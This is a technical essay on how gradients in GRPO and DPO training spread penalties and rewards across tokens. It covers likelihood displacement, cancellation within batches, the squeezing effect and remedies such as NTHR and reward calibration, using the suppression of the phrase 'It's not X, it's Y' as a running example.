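### Similar contexts and similar errors

A full gradient has one entry for every weight, which makes these inner products expensive to compute and hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues approximate them with the last layer alone. Just before that layer, the network has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to produce the logits. The gradient of token $j$'s log-probability with respect to $W$ is $r_jh_j^\top$, where $r_j$ is the prediction error: 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token, minus the probabilities $\pi_j$ that the model gave them. The inner product then splits into two factors:

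$$\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\approx\langle h_j,h_k\rangle\,\langle r_j,r_k\rangle.$$

The first factor measures how similar the contexts are, and it is rarely close to zero. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, compared hidden states from different prompts and responses. Their cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with minimums of 0.25 and 0.04. Almost any two contexts are therefore coupled to some degree.

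The second factor is more selective. If both tokens are the same word $o$, it equals

$$\langle r_j,r_k\rangle=(1-\pi_j(o))(1-\pi_k(o))+\sum_{v\neq o}\pi_j(v)\,\pi_k(v).$$

Cheng and colleagues give only the first product, which is accurate when the two contexts have few likely alternatives in common. The sum they leave out is never negative, so their expression is a lower bound. For two uses of the same word, the product is 0.64 if each has probability 0.2, but only 0.0001 if each has probability 0.99. Coupling between identical tokens is therefore strong only where the model gave both a probability well below 1.

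For two different words, $o_j$ and $o_k$, the factor is

$$-\pi_j(o_k)-\pi_k(o_j)+\sum_v\pi_j(v)\,\pi_k(v),$$

which is close to zero if neither word was likely in the other's place. Words that compete for the same place are an exception. If "not" has probability 0.2 and "a" has 0.3 in both contexts, and every other word is rare, the factor is about −0.37. A penalty on "not" in one answer then makes "a" more likely in similar places elsewhere.

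Tomihari also proves that if hidden states never point in opposing directions, the last-layer part of a rewarded update favours the sampled token above all others in every context. By the same algebra, a penalty lowers that token's log-probability more than any other's in every context. The size of the drop depends on how similar the hidden states are, but this part of the update cannot lower the probability of "not" in the formula while raising it in "It's not raining". Only changes in earlier layers, which reshape the hidden states, could do that.

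### A worked case

Suppose a response with advantage −1 contains "It's not a course, it's a journey". In an unrelated conversation about the weather, the model has just written "It's" and may continue with "not raining". Assume every hidden state has length 1 and any two have an inner product of 0.6, which is close to Tomihari's averages. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities and assumes that each other word is rare. The last two columns give the change in log-probability for a step with $\eta/N=1$.

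| Penalised token | Same token elsewhere | Probabilities | Change in the formula | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" after "It's" | "not" in "It's not raining" | 0.20 and 0.20 | −0.64 | −0.38 |
| "it's" after "It's not a course," | "it's" after an ordinary comma | 0.95 and 0.05 | −0.0025 | −0.029 |

The harmless "not" loses 60% as much log-probability as the penalised one. So the entry token, which already receives most of the downward push, is also the one whose penalty spreads furthest to other text.

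In the second row, the penalty on the second "it's" barely changes its probability within the formula, where softmax is nearly flat, but lowers the probability of "it's" after ordinary commas about 11 times as much. Both changes are small, but a larger penalty on the continuation would increase them in proportion. To make the completion rarer without making the same words rarer elsewhere, the model has to learn in its earlier layers to tell the two contexts apart.

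### Tokens that move against their own advantage

Cheng and colleagues measured these effects in reinforcement learning itself. They trained three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. They computed the log-probability of every sampled token before and after individual training steps.

The probabilities of nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage, which the researchers call token flipping. Correct and incorrect responses had similar proportions of tokens that became more or less likely, and the changes were of similar size. Most of the flipping disappeared when the researchers removed the incorrect responses from the update, so it came mainly from the interaction between the two groups. They counted any change in log-probability above one millionth,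 so some of the flips may be too small to matter. Even so, penalizing a response does not reliably make each token in it less likely.

They also tested whether the tokens picked out by the formula drive the changes. For each token under study, they compared a normal update with one that left out a chosen set of other tokens. When the omitted tokens were random, the studied token was more likely after the normal update than after the reduced one in about 50% of cases, as chance would predict. When the omitted tokens were occurrences of the same word that the model had also predicted with low confidence, the figure was about 75%, and the average difference in log-probability was 0.03. Relaxing either condition weakened the effect. Updating only the last layer gave almost the same result as updating the whole network.

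The approximation is rougher for individual tokens. Updating only the last layer moved a token in the same direction as a full update about 70% of the time, compared with about half by chance. The masking test also used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, so the sizes in the formula may not carry over to ordinary training runs. Adam rescales the gradient of each weight, and its first step uses little more than the gradient's sign. Cheng and colleagues avoided it because it would have hidden the contributions they wanted to measure.

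### The cancellation hypothesis

Spillover from bad responses can meet an equal and opposite spillover from good ones. Within a GRPO group the advantages add up to zero. If a word occurs equally often in all the responses, in similar contexts and with similar confidence, the pushes on it add up to zero as well. Let $m_{i,u}$ measure how strongly response $i$ contributes to some direction of change $u$, such as "make 'the' more likely", and let $\bar m_u$ be its average over the group. The push that remains is

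$$S_u=\sum_i A_i\,m_{i,u}=\sum_i A_i\,(m_{i,u}-\bar m_u).$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the covariance between the advantage and the presence of $u$. Updates to words shared by successful and unsuccessful responses cancel, while words more typical of successful responses become more likely. Cheng and colleagues' cancellation hypothesis is that this filtering produces useful credit assignment.

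Every policy gradient has this property in expectation, which is why the push on "course" in the previous section averaged to zero. Cancellation within a batch brings a single noisy step closer to that average. Within a batch, a "the" in one response can also offset a "the" at a quite different place in another.

The evidence so far supports the hypothesis. Updates from correct responses alone mostly raised the probability of formatting and template words, while the full GRPO update shifted the increases towards words used in reasoning, such as conjunctions. To test whether the tokens that became more likely were useful, the researchers estimated how much each sampled token improved the chance of a correct answer. They generated 256 continuations with the token in place and 256 from the point just before it, then compared the success rates. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely helped more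 on average than those it had made less likely, even within incorrect responses. The gap was largest at the 40% of positions where the model was least certain. It grew with larger batches and more responses per prompt but remained small, on the order of thousandths of a unit of reward.

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, but its updates still distinguish to some extent between decisive steps and filler, because the change in a token's probability also depends on every other token in the batch. The method is commonly described as unable to make this distinction. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) correctly proves that the advantage is uniform within a response, but its conclusion that GRPO cannot distinguish decisive steps from filler does not account for the effect of other tokens.

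*DaGRPO* (2025) treats the same arithmetic as a source of harmful conflict, because when a good and a bad response contain the same token after the same preceding text, their gradients pull in opposite directions and can cancel almost completely. For suppression, this cancellation seems right, since nothing in the text before two responses diverge explains why one of them scored worse. The analysis does identify a practical weakness in versions of GRPO that average over each response's length, where the push on a token is its advantage divided by that length. If a bad response has 200 tokens and a good one with an equal and opposite advantage has 400, their shared opening is pushed down twice as hard as it is pushed up.

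### Why the entry token gets little protection

Cancellation protects words that good and bad responses use about equally. An entry token is by definition more common in bad ones. Take the group from the first section, with three good responses at an advantage of 0.58 and one bad response at −1.73, and suppose that the bad one contains "It's not". The effect on "not" in the weather conversation depends on how many of the good responses also contain "It's not", with the same probabilities and hidden-state similarities as before:

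| Good responses containing "It's not" | Change in log-probability of the harmless "not" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.22 |
| 1 | −0.44 |
| 0 | −0.67 |

In the earlier example, the formula and the harmless "It's not" sentences each followed "It's" with probability 0.1. If every response contains "It's" once, only one good response in nine contains "It's not". On average, the good responses cancel only a ninth of the penalty that would otherwise reach the harmless sentences. Good responses protect words such as "a" and "the" far more, because nearly every response contains them.

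A group with no good response is worse still. If all four responses contain the formula and all score 0, every GRPO advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A method with some other baseline may still penalise all four, with no good response to offset the penalty on their harmless words. *TTPO* (2026) faces this problem because it applies GRPO only to responses it has classed as negative. It limits the damage by penalising only half of the tokens, chosen mainly for their low probability, on the grounds that locally correct tokens usually have high probability. Such a mask would tend to exempt the continuation of an undesired sequence, because the continuation's tokens are often almost certain once the sequence has begun.

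Cancellation can also weaken the reinforcement of good responses. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, ran a single GRPO update per question on small models and found that some correct responses gained little probability or lost some, a form of likelihood displacement. The gains were often several times larger when the update ignored the incorrect responses. Gains were smallest when the incorrect responses were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format, and so shared much of their text with the correct ones. The penalties also helped, however, since removing them altogether reduced the average score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model by 1.3%.

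### Keeping good and bad responses together

Common training software weakens cancellation by accident. It samples a large batch of responses, splits it into mini-batches and updates the model after each one. Responses to the same prompt can end up in different mini-batches, where their advantages no longer add up to zero. A later mini-batch cannot fully restore the cancellation, because the model has already changed.

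Cheng and colleagues tried two changes. Query-preserved mini-batching keeps all responses to one prompt in the same update. Reward-balanced batching collects responses until good and bad ones each make up a sufficient share, then updates the model. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
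| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain was on the 7B model, partly because baseline training collapsed there. On the other two models, the combined changes added 4.2 and 1.7 points, though scores on a few individual benchmarks fell slightly. Doing the opposite, by putting good and bad responses into separate mini-batches, lowered performance substantially.

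These experiments did not test removing a phrase. Keeping responses to the same prompt together would be easy to try on a mannerism, and it should protect the ordinary words around it. Balancing the rewards is harder. If a habit appears in one response in a hundred, balancing would require discarding most of the good responses or waiting a long time for bad ones. Neither change would do much to protect "It's not raining" unless the good responses contain sentences like it.

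*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty wherever a bad response resembles the good ones. It uses the first factor of the same factorisation. For each prompt, it finds the main directions along which the hidden states of the good responses vary. It then penalises each token in a bad response more heavily the more of its hidden state lies outside those directions. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 57.0 with this method, compared with 53.1 for GRPO and 52.1 for a method that simply gives more weight to penalties.

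The method has a weakness at the point where good and bad responses diverge. In Lin and colleagues' derivation, the hidden state summarises the text before the token. If a good and a bad response are identical up to and including "It's not", they have the same hidden state there, whatever comes next. The method could therefore soften the penalty on the word that commits the bad response to the formula.

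*GAW-PO* (2026), a method for preference training rather than reinforcement learning, avoids this by comparing gradients, which include the prediction error. It weights each token of a rejected response by the inner product between that token's gradient and the gradients of preferred responses, using both the preferred response from the same pair and an average over the dataset. Matching words by their input embeddings would be simpler, but input embeddings ignore context, so a rejected "not" would count as shared whenever the preferred response contained "not" anywhere.

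### A habit that spread from one setting to others

The formula applies to rewards as well as penalties. The best-documented case of spread in a commercial model, the goblin habit, began with a reward for the "Nerdy" personality. That reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, but training applied it only when the prompt asked for that personality. OpenAI then tracked the words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

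An equal proportional rise with and without the prompt fits the formula, which predicts changes in log-probability. "Goblin" is a rare word almost everywhere, so the factor $(1-\pi_j(o))(1-\pi_k(o))$ is close to 1 in both settings. Whether the rise is equal then depends on the hidden states, and the settings differ only in one set of instructions. This comparison is better evidence for shared weights than the spread across later models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, but the company also found many answers mentioning them in GPT-5.5's supervised training data. Training on reused outputs could explain that increase without the effect the formula describes.

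OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. It also added an instruction to its coding tool Codex, because GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. A search for related habits turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. So even for single words, someone had to separate the habit from legitimate uses.

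A penalty should spread in the same way, so penalising "It's not X, it's Y" in essays would probably make it rarer in emails and technical answers too. This helps if the pattern is unwanted everywhere, but it would also make the model less likely to say "It's not the processor, it's the disk" in the conversation about the slow computer, where that is the right reply.

### Features that are easy to extract

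To spare that reply, the model has to base its behaviour on whether the correction is useful, not on its form. An early experiment suggests that reinforcement learning favours whichever feature the model can detect more easily. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train the small model GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The model earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature and for negative text if it did not. In one task the target was a rating above 6 out of 10. Prompts with such a rating usually also had an irrelevant feature, the word "review" next to the rating, so the model could score well in training by following either.

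The researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could learn each feature from the model's internal representations. When both features fit the training data equally well, the model tended to follow the easier one. Adding prompts that contained the irrelevant feature without the target corrected this, but harder targets required more of them. These prompts had to make up 1% of the data in a task based on "film" and "movie", 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task based on counting white space. At 50%, the model did badly on white-space prompts with both features, possibly because it had learned to write negative text every time.

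The parallel with mannerisms is loose, because these features were in the prompt rather than the model's own output, and the researchers set aside runs in which training had failed to produce a good policy. Still, the form of "It's not X, it's Y" is easy to detect, while its usefulness depends on what the reader already believes. To teach the model when the formula is useful, training would need many responses in which it is useful and scores well. The positive advantages of those responses would also offset the penalty on "not" from other responses. A reward based on the form alone gives them negative advantages, so they add to the penalty instead.

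## When suppressing bad responses also lowers good ones

Penalizing bad responses can also make good ones less likely. DPO, for example, rewards the model only for widening the log-probability gap between a preferred and a rejected response. The gap widens even if both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further. The loss can therefore fall as intended while the average log-probability of the preferred responses also falls, a problem that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

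The probability that the preferred response loses must go to other text. If that text is equally good, the displacement does little harm. Razin and colleagues call the displacement catastrophic if the probability goes to something much worse, such as an answer with the opposite meaning.

### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

The simplest case involves one prompt and one-token answers. The researchers asked models whether they agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts.

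| Model | Preferred and rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

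Some earlier work had attributed displacement to training on multiple examples or on multi-token responses, but this experiment used a single example and single-token responses. In the last row the displacement is very large but harmless, because the probability went to other spellings of "Yes". The harmful cases are those where the preferred and rejected tokens have similar meanings.

The last layer of the network explains how this happens. Its matrix $W$ has one row for each token, called the token's unembedding, and a token's logit is the inner product of its row with the hidden state $h$. When both answers are single tokens, the softmax denominators cancel, and the gap that DPO widens is

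$$\log\frac{p(y_+)}{p(y_-)}=\langle W_{+}-W_{-},\,h\rangle.$$

Training therefore moves the hidden state in the direction $W_+-W_-$. This changes the logit of any other token $v$ in proportion to $\langle W_v,\,W_+-W_-\rangle$.

Suppose each unembedding is a single number that measures agreement: −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" gives +0.5, which points towards agreement. Adding this difference to the hidden state changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. Real unembeddings have many dimensions, and training also adjusts the unembeddings themselves, which pushes "No" back up. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

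### A score for pairs that are too similar

For longer responses, the hidden states matter as well. The relevant quantity is the inner product from the previous section, which multiplies the similarity of two contexts by the similarity of two prediction errors. Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients for the prediction errors were mostly positive, so they replaced them all with 1. If $H_+$ is the sum of the hidden states over the preferred response and $H_-$ the sum over the rejected one, their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

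$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\lVert H_+\rVert^2.$$

A high score predicts that lowering the rejected response will drag the preferred one down too.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets and trained models of one to eight billion parameters on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On the dataset UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's scores, the more training lowered the probability of the preferred responses. Training on subsets with low scores raised it. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only the final hidden states predicted displacement. Nearly all hidden states have positive inner products with one another, so pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high, and the researchers corrected for length when they used the score to filter data.

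### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Displacement can defeat the purpose of training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in a benchmark of unsafe requests, and a refusal was preferred to a response that complied. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them.

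After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training made no attempt to preserve helpfulness, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop. As with "No" and "Never", training made one refusal more likely relative to another, but moved probability from refusals in general to harmful answers.

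DPO increased refusals instead of reducing them when it was trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. Adding a term that directly rewarded the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.

Filtering works better for refusals than for mannerisms. The best pair for isolating a mannerism such as "It's not a course, it's a journey" is two answers that differ only in that sentence. Such a pair would score among the highest, so the filter would discard it.

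### When both probabilities move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact condition under which the two responses move in the same direction. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. For a small DPO step,

$$\Delta\log p(y_+)\approx C\big(\lVert g_+\rVert^2-\langle g_+,g_-\rangle\big),$$

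$$\Delta\log p(y_-)\approx C\big(\langle g_+,g_-\rangle-\lVert g_-\rVert^2\big),$$

where $C$ is a positive number. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which the researchers call gradient entanglement. There are three possible outcomes:

| Inner product $\langle g_+,g_-\rangle$ | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both $\lVert g_+\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g_-\rVert^2$ | Rises | Falls |
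| Larger than $\lVert g_+\rVert^2$, smaller than $\lVert g_-\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Larger than $\lVert g_-\rVert^2$, smaller than $\lVert g_+\rVert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

For example, let $g_+$ have length 1 and $g_-$ length 1.5, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The inner product is 1.2, so the changes are −0.2 for the preferred response and −1.05 for the rejected one. If the lengths are swapped, the changes are +1.05 and +0.2. The gap grows by 0.85 in both cases, so the two results are equally good under the DPO loss. For suppression, the second is the worse failure, because the undesired text becomes more likely even though the loss falls.

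Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often had the larger gradient. In those cases, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses, as it did when they trained Mistral 7B on a dataset of summaries. Methods that explicitly rewarded the preferred response's log-probability kept it rising.

They also traced the effect to particular tokens. Suppose the two responses are identical apart from one word in the middle. Before that word, the two gradients cancel. At that word, the preferred token becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. After it, both responses contain the same tokens, but the model may assign them lower probability in the rejected response. The prediction error is then larger in the rejected response, so its downward push outweighs the preferred response's upward push, and the preferred response loses a little probability at every remaining token.

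An experiment in which GPT-2 small classified the sentiment of tweets supported this. When the answers were just "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", it became less likely, and it fell further when the shared ending was "sentiment based on my judgement". The one-token result differs from what Razin and colleagues saw with "No" and "Never". Yuan and colleagues' proof for one-token answers assumes fixed hidden states, but in the earlier example "Yes" became more likely because the hidden state moved. Yuan and colleagues also used opposite answers rather than near-synonyms.

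This is a problem when an undesired sequence appears near the start of a long answer. If the preferred version replaces "It's not a course, it's a journey" but leaves the next three paragraphs unchanged, all three can lose probability. A later section describes preference training that avoids this by comparing single tokens.

### The same effect in GRPO

Both of these studies concern preference training, not reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues looked for the effect in GRPO in the experiment described above, where some correct answers gained little or no probability from an update. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. The term is broader than Razin and colleagues' because it covers correct answers whose probability rises too little as well as those whose probability falls.

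The cause is again the similarity between good and bad responses. Deng and colleagues proved that a correct response gains less probability when the penalised tokens have hidden states and prediction errors similar to its own. They ranked questions by a score based on this result, and the top ten included five or six of the ten questions whose correct answers gained least, compared with about two for a random ranking. In one incorrect answer, the tokens whose penalties most harmed correct answers included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". These tokens came from correct steps in a calculation that went wrong later, and correct answers to the same question needed them too.

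Their remedy, Negative Token Hidden Reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on such tokens. For each group of responses it works as follows:

1. For each token $k'$ in an incorrect response, it estimates how much a penalty on that token would lower the correct responses. In the notation of the previous section, the estimate is $s_{k'}=\sum_k\langle h_k,h_{k'}\rangle\langle r_k,r_{k'}\rangle$, with the sum running over every token of every correct response.
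2. It computes the same quantity for the tokens of each correct response and takes the average for that response. The smallest of these averages, times a chosen factor $\beta$, becomes the threshold.
3. It selects the tokens of incorrect responses whose $s_{k'}$ exceeds the threshold.
4. It multiplies their advantage by a number $\eta$ below 1. With $\eta=0$ they receive no penalty at all.

On every question tested, a single update with $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0$ raised the probability of correct answers more than a plain GRPO update did. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less, so the choice of tokens mattered. The next table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after full training.

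| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training set | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The gains are consistent, but the evidence comes from small models and little data. For the 3B model, the average improved only because the score on the small AMC benchmark rose from 35.0 to 47.5, while scores on two larger benchmarks fell.

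NTHR protects only what the good responses in the same group contain. If one of them includes "It's not raining", NTHR may reduce the penalty on "not" in a response penalised for the formula. Otherwise, "not" receives the full penalty, and harmless sentences containing it in other conversations become less likely, as before.

### Collapse in search agents

Displacement can build up during training until the run fails. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn to answer questions by querying a search engine. GRPO often collapses in this setting, while earlier work found PPO comparatively stable.

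In Qwen2.5 models, the log-probability of correct responses at first stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the log-probability declined slowly, although the reward was still rising. The log-probability then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training collapsed. All four models, with three or seven billion parameters, collapsed within 300 steps.

A growing share of the wrong answers opened with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, reaching about 60% by step 140. GRPO penalised these searches because of the mistakes that followed. Rewards and penalties on identical openings should cancel, as described in the previous section, but differently worded queries can retrieve the same documents, and the penalty on one wording need not match the reward for another.

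As the decline continues, each penalty does more damage than the last, because less likely tokens have larger prediction errors and therefore larger gradients. Late in training, a single update lowered the likelihood of correct responses for more than half of the sampled questions.

The researchers added a penalty for lost probability to the GRPO loss, applied only to responses with a zero or positive advantage. When a whole search query or answer has become less likely, it penalizes the tokens within it whose probability fell. With this penalty, training no longer collapsed, and the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.350 to 0.480 for the 7B base model and from 0.336 to 0.441 for the 3B instruction-tuned model. The baseline scores come from the best version of each GRPO model before it collapsed.

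These results show that protecting good responses stabilises training, but not that displacement is the only cause of collapse. The new term limits sudden changes to the model in general, much as a KL penalty does, so it could also help if collapse had another cause. Other researchers have blamed collapse on a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model on them.

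### Where the removed probability goes

A penalty discourages certain text without specifying what should replace it. If training lowers one token's logit and leaves the others unchanged, softmax multiplies all other probabilities by the same factor, so the most likely alternative gains the most probability. When the target is a mannerism, that alternative may be a paraphrase with the same fault, such as "It isn't just a course but a journey".

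A policy-gradient step favours the likeliest alternative even more, because it also changes the other logits. Penalising token $o$ with a step of size $s$ lowers its logit by $s(1-p_o)$ and raises the logit of every other token $v$ by $s\,p_v$. To first order, the log-probability of $v$ changes by

$$\Delta\log p_v=s\Big(p_v+p_o-\sum_u p_u^2\Big),$$

which can be negative. Unlikely alternatives may thus lose probability although the penalty was aimed at something else.

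The table below applies this to a made-up case in which the model chooses among four sentences to end a paragraph. Each sentence is a single option with its own logit. Training penalises only the formula and stops when the formula's probability reaches 1%. The "equal factor" column shows what would happen if the other three sentences kept their relative probabilities.

| Ending | Before | Equal factor | Policy gradient |
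|---|---|---|---|
| "It's not a course, it's a journey" | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| A paraphrase with the same contrast | 35% | 69% | 93% |
| A plain sentence | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| Anything else | 5% | 10% | 2% |

The formula has almost disappeared, but the model now writes a contrast of this kind 94% of the time, up from 85%. The plain sentence, which nobody penalised, is less than half as likely as before. This training run looks excellent on the first of the three tests of success, the rate in normal sampling, if the test counts only the original wording.

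The "equal factor" column is also the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective described earlier, for the right penalty strength. A KL penalty therefore pulls the model back towards that distribution. The paraphrase's probability still doubles at this optimum, and preventing that requires a reward that also penalises the paraphrase.

Ren and Sutherland call this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. They used it to explain why running DPO for too long on responses from another source makes even the desired outputs less likely. The formula above shows why such data are risky. If the rejected token already has a probability near zero and the alternatives have 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a penalty changes the alternatives' log-probabilities by +0.16$s$, −0.34$s$ and −0.44$s$. Only the most likely token gains probability, and it may not be the one in the preferred response.

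Reinforcement learning is partly protected from this because it penalises only what the model has just written, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset keeps penalising the same rejected responses. DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, argues that it often shrinks too little when the rejected response is already easy to dismiss. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and defines a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

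### Training on wrong answers alone

Training on penalties alone can work very well in mathematics, which is surprising if penalties displace good responses and squeeze out alternatives. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems, using only correct responses in one version of the training and only incorrect ones in another.

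The experiments used Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Training on incorrect responses alone improved on the original model across the range of $k$, up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. After this training, Qwen3-4B solved 94.0% of problems in the MATH benchmark at the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after GRPO. Training on correct responses alone improved the 7B model's first attempts, but with more than eight attempts the model did worse than the original.

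Zhu and colleagues explain the result by the same redistribution of probability. Penalizing a wrong step moves probability to alternatives that were already fairly likely under the model. It also preserves variety in the output. With penalties, entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, stayed close to that of the original model, while rewarding correct responses made it drop quickly.

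Several differences reconcile this with the evidence of displacement, the most important being the quality of the alternatives. A model that is good at mathematics has many correct continuations among its likeliest options, so probability taken from an error tends to go to useful ones. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested this by repeating the comparison on different tasks. Training on negative samples alone worked about as well as training on positive samples alone where the model was already strong, but positive samples consistently worked better on logic tasks where the model was weak. A model with a strong habit of writing "It's not X, it's Y" resembles the weak model in this respect, because its likeliest alternatives may well have the same fault.

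The studies also measure different things. Deng and colleagues tracked the probability of particular correct responses, while Zhu and colleagues counted problems solved. That count can rise even when one correct solution loses probability, as long as others gain enough. The two groups agree that penalties are useful overall, since Deng and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse without them.

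Penalizing wrong answers in mathematics also differs from penalizing a sentence form, because a wrong answer scores no better when the model rephrases it. If a reward detects only one wording of a mannerism, the model can avoid the penalty by paraphrasing.

Nearly correct answers cause the most displacement in Deng and colleagues' experiments, but *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which models learned much more from such answers than from random wrong ones. Both results are plausible. When a response is right until one step, the model can learn exactly what to change, but penalizing the many tokens that the response shares with correct ones can also lower the probability of those correct responses.

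Penalties may also affect text unlike the training data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's updates into a positive and a negative part. The positive part accounted for most of the effect on familiar data. The negative part had no clear effect there but influenced results on unfamiliar data later in training. That influence may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

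### The disentanglement band

DPO gives the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one equal weight. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, asked which weights would let the rejected response fall without taking the preferred one with it. Let $r$ be the weight on the preferred response divided by the weight on the rejected one, and let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity of the two gradients. When $\rho$ is positive, as it usually is, the preferred response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise if

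$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_-\rVert}{\lVert g_+\rVert}\;\le\; r\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g_-\rVert}{\lVert g_+\rVert}.$$

The researchers call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both responses fall, and above it both rise.

In the earlier numerical example, with gradients of length 1 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8, the band runs from 1.2 to about 1.9. DPO's ratio of 1 lies below it, which is why both responses fell. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the band is the ratio of the two lengths, 1.5. With that weight, the preferred response rises by 0.3 and the rejected one falls by 0.45.

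Chen and colleagues' fix, reward calibration, keeps the ratio near this midpoint. At each step it estimates the lengths of the two gradients from the last trainable layer, smooths the estimates over time and rescales the two pushes accordingly. Yuan and colleagues had already proposed the same target ratio. Calibration works with most preference-training methods and adds little training time. Mistral-7B took 11.4 hours to train with it, compared with about 11 without.

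Its effect depends on how badly training went without it. The table gives average scores on six general benchmarks for DPO and two other preference-training methods, SimPO and DDRO.

| Model and method | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
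| Qwen2.5-7B, DDRO | 45.25 | 45.20 |

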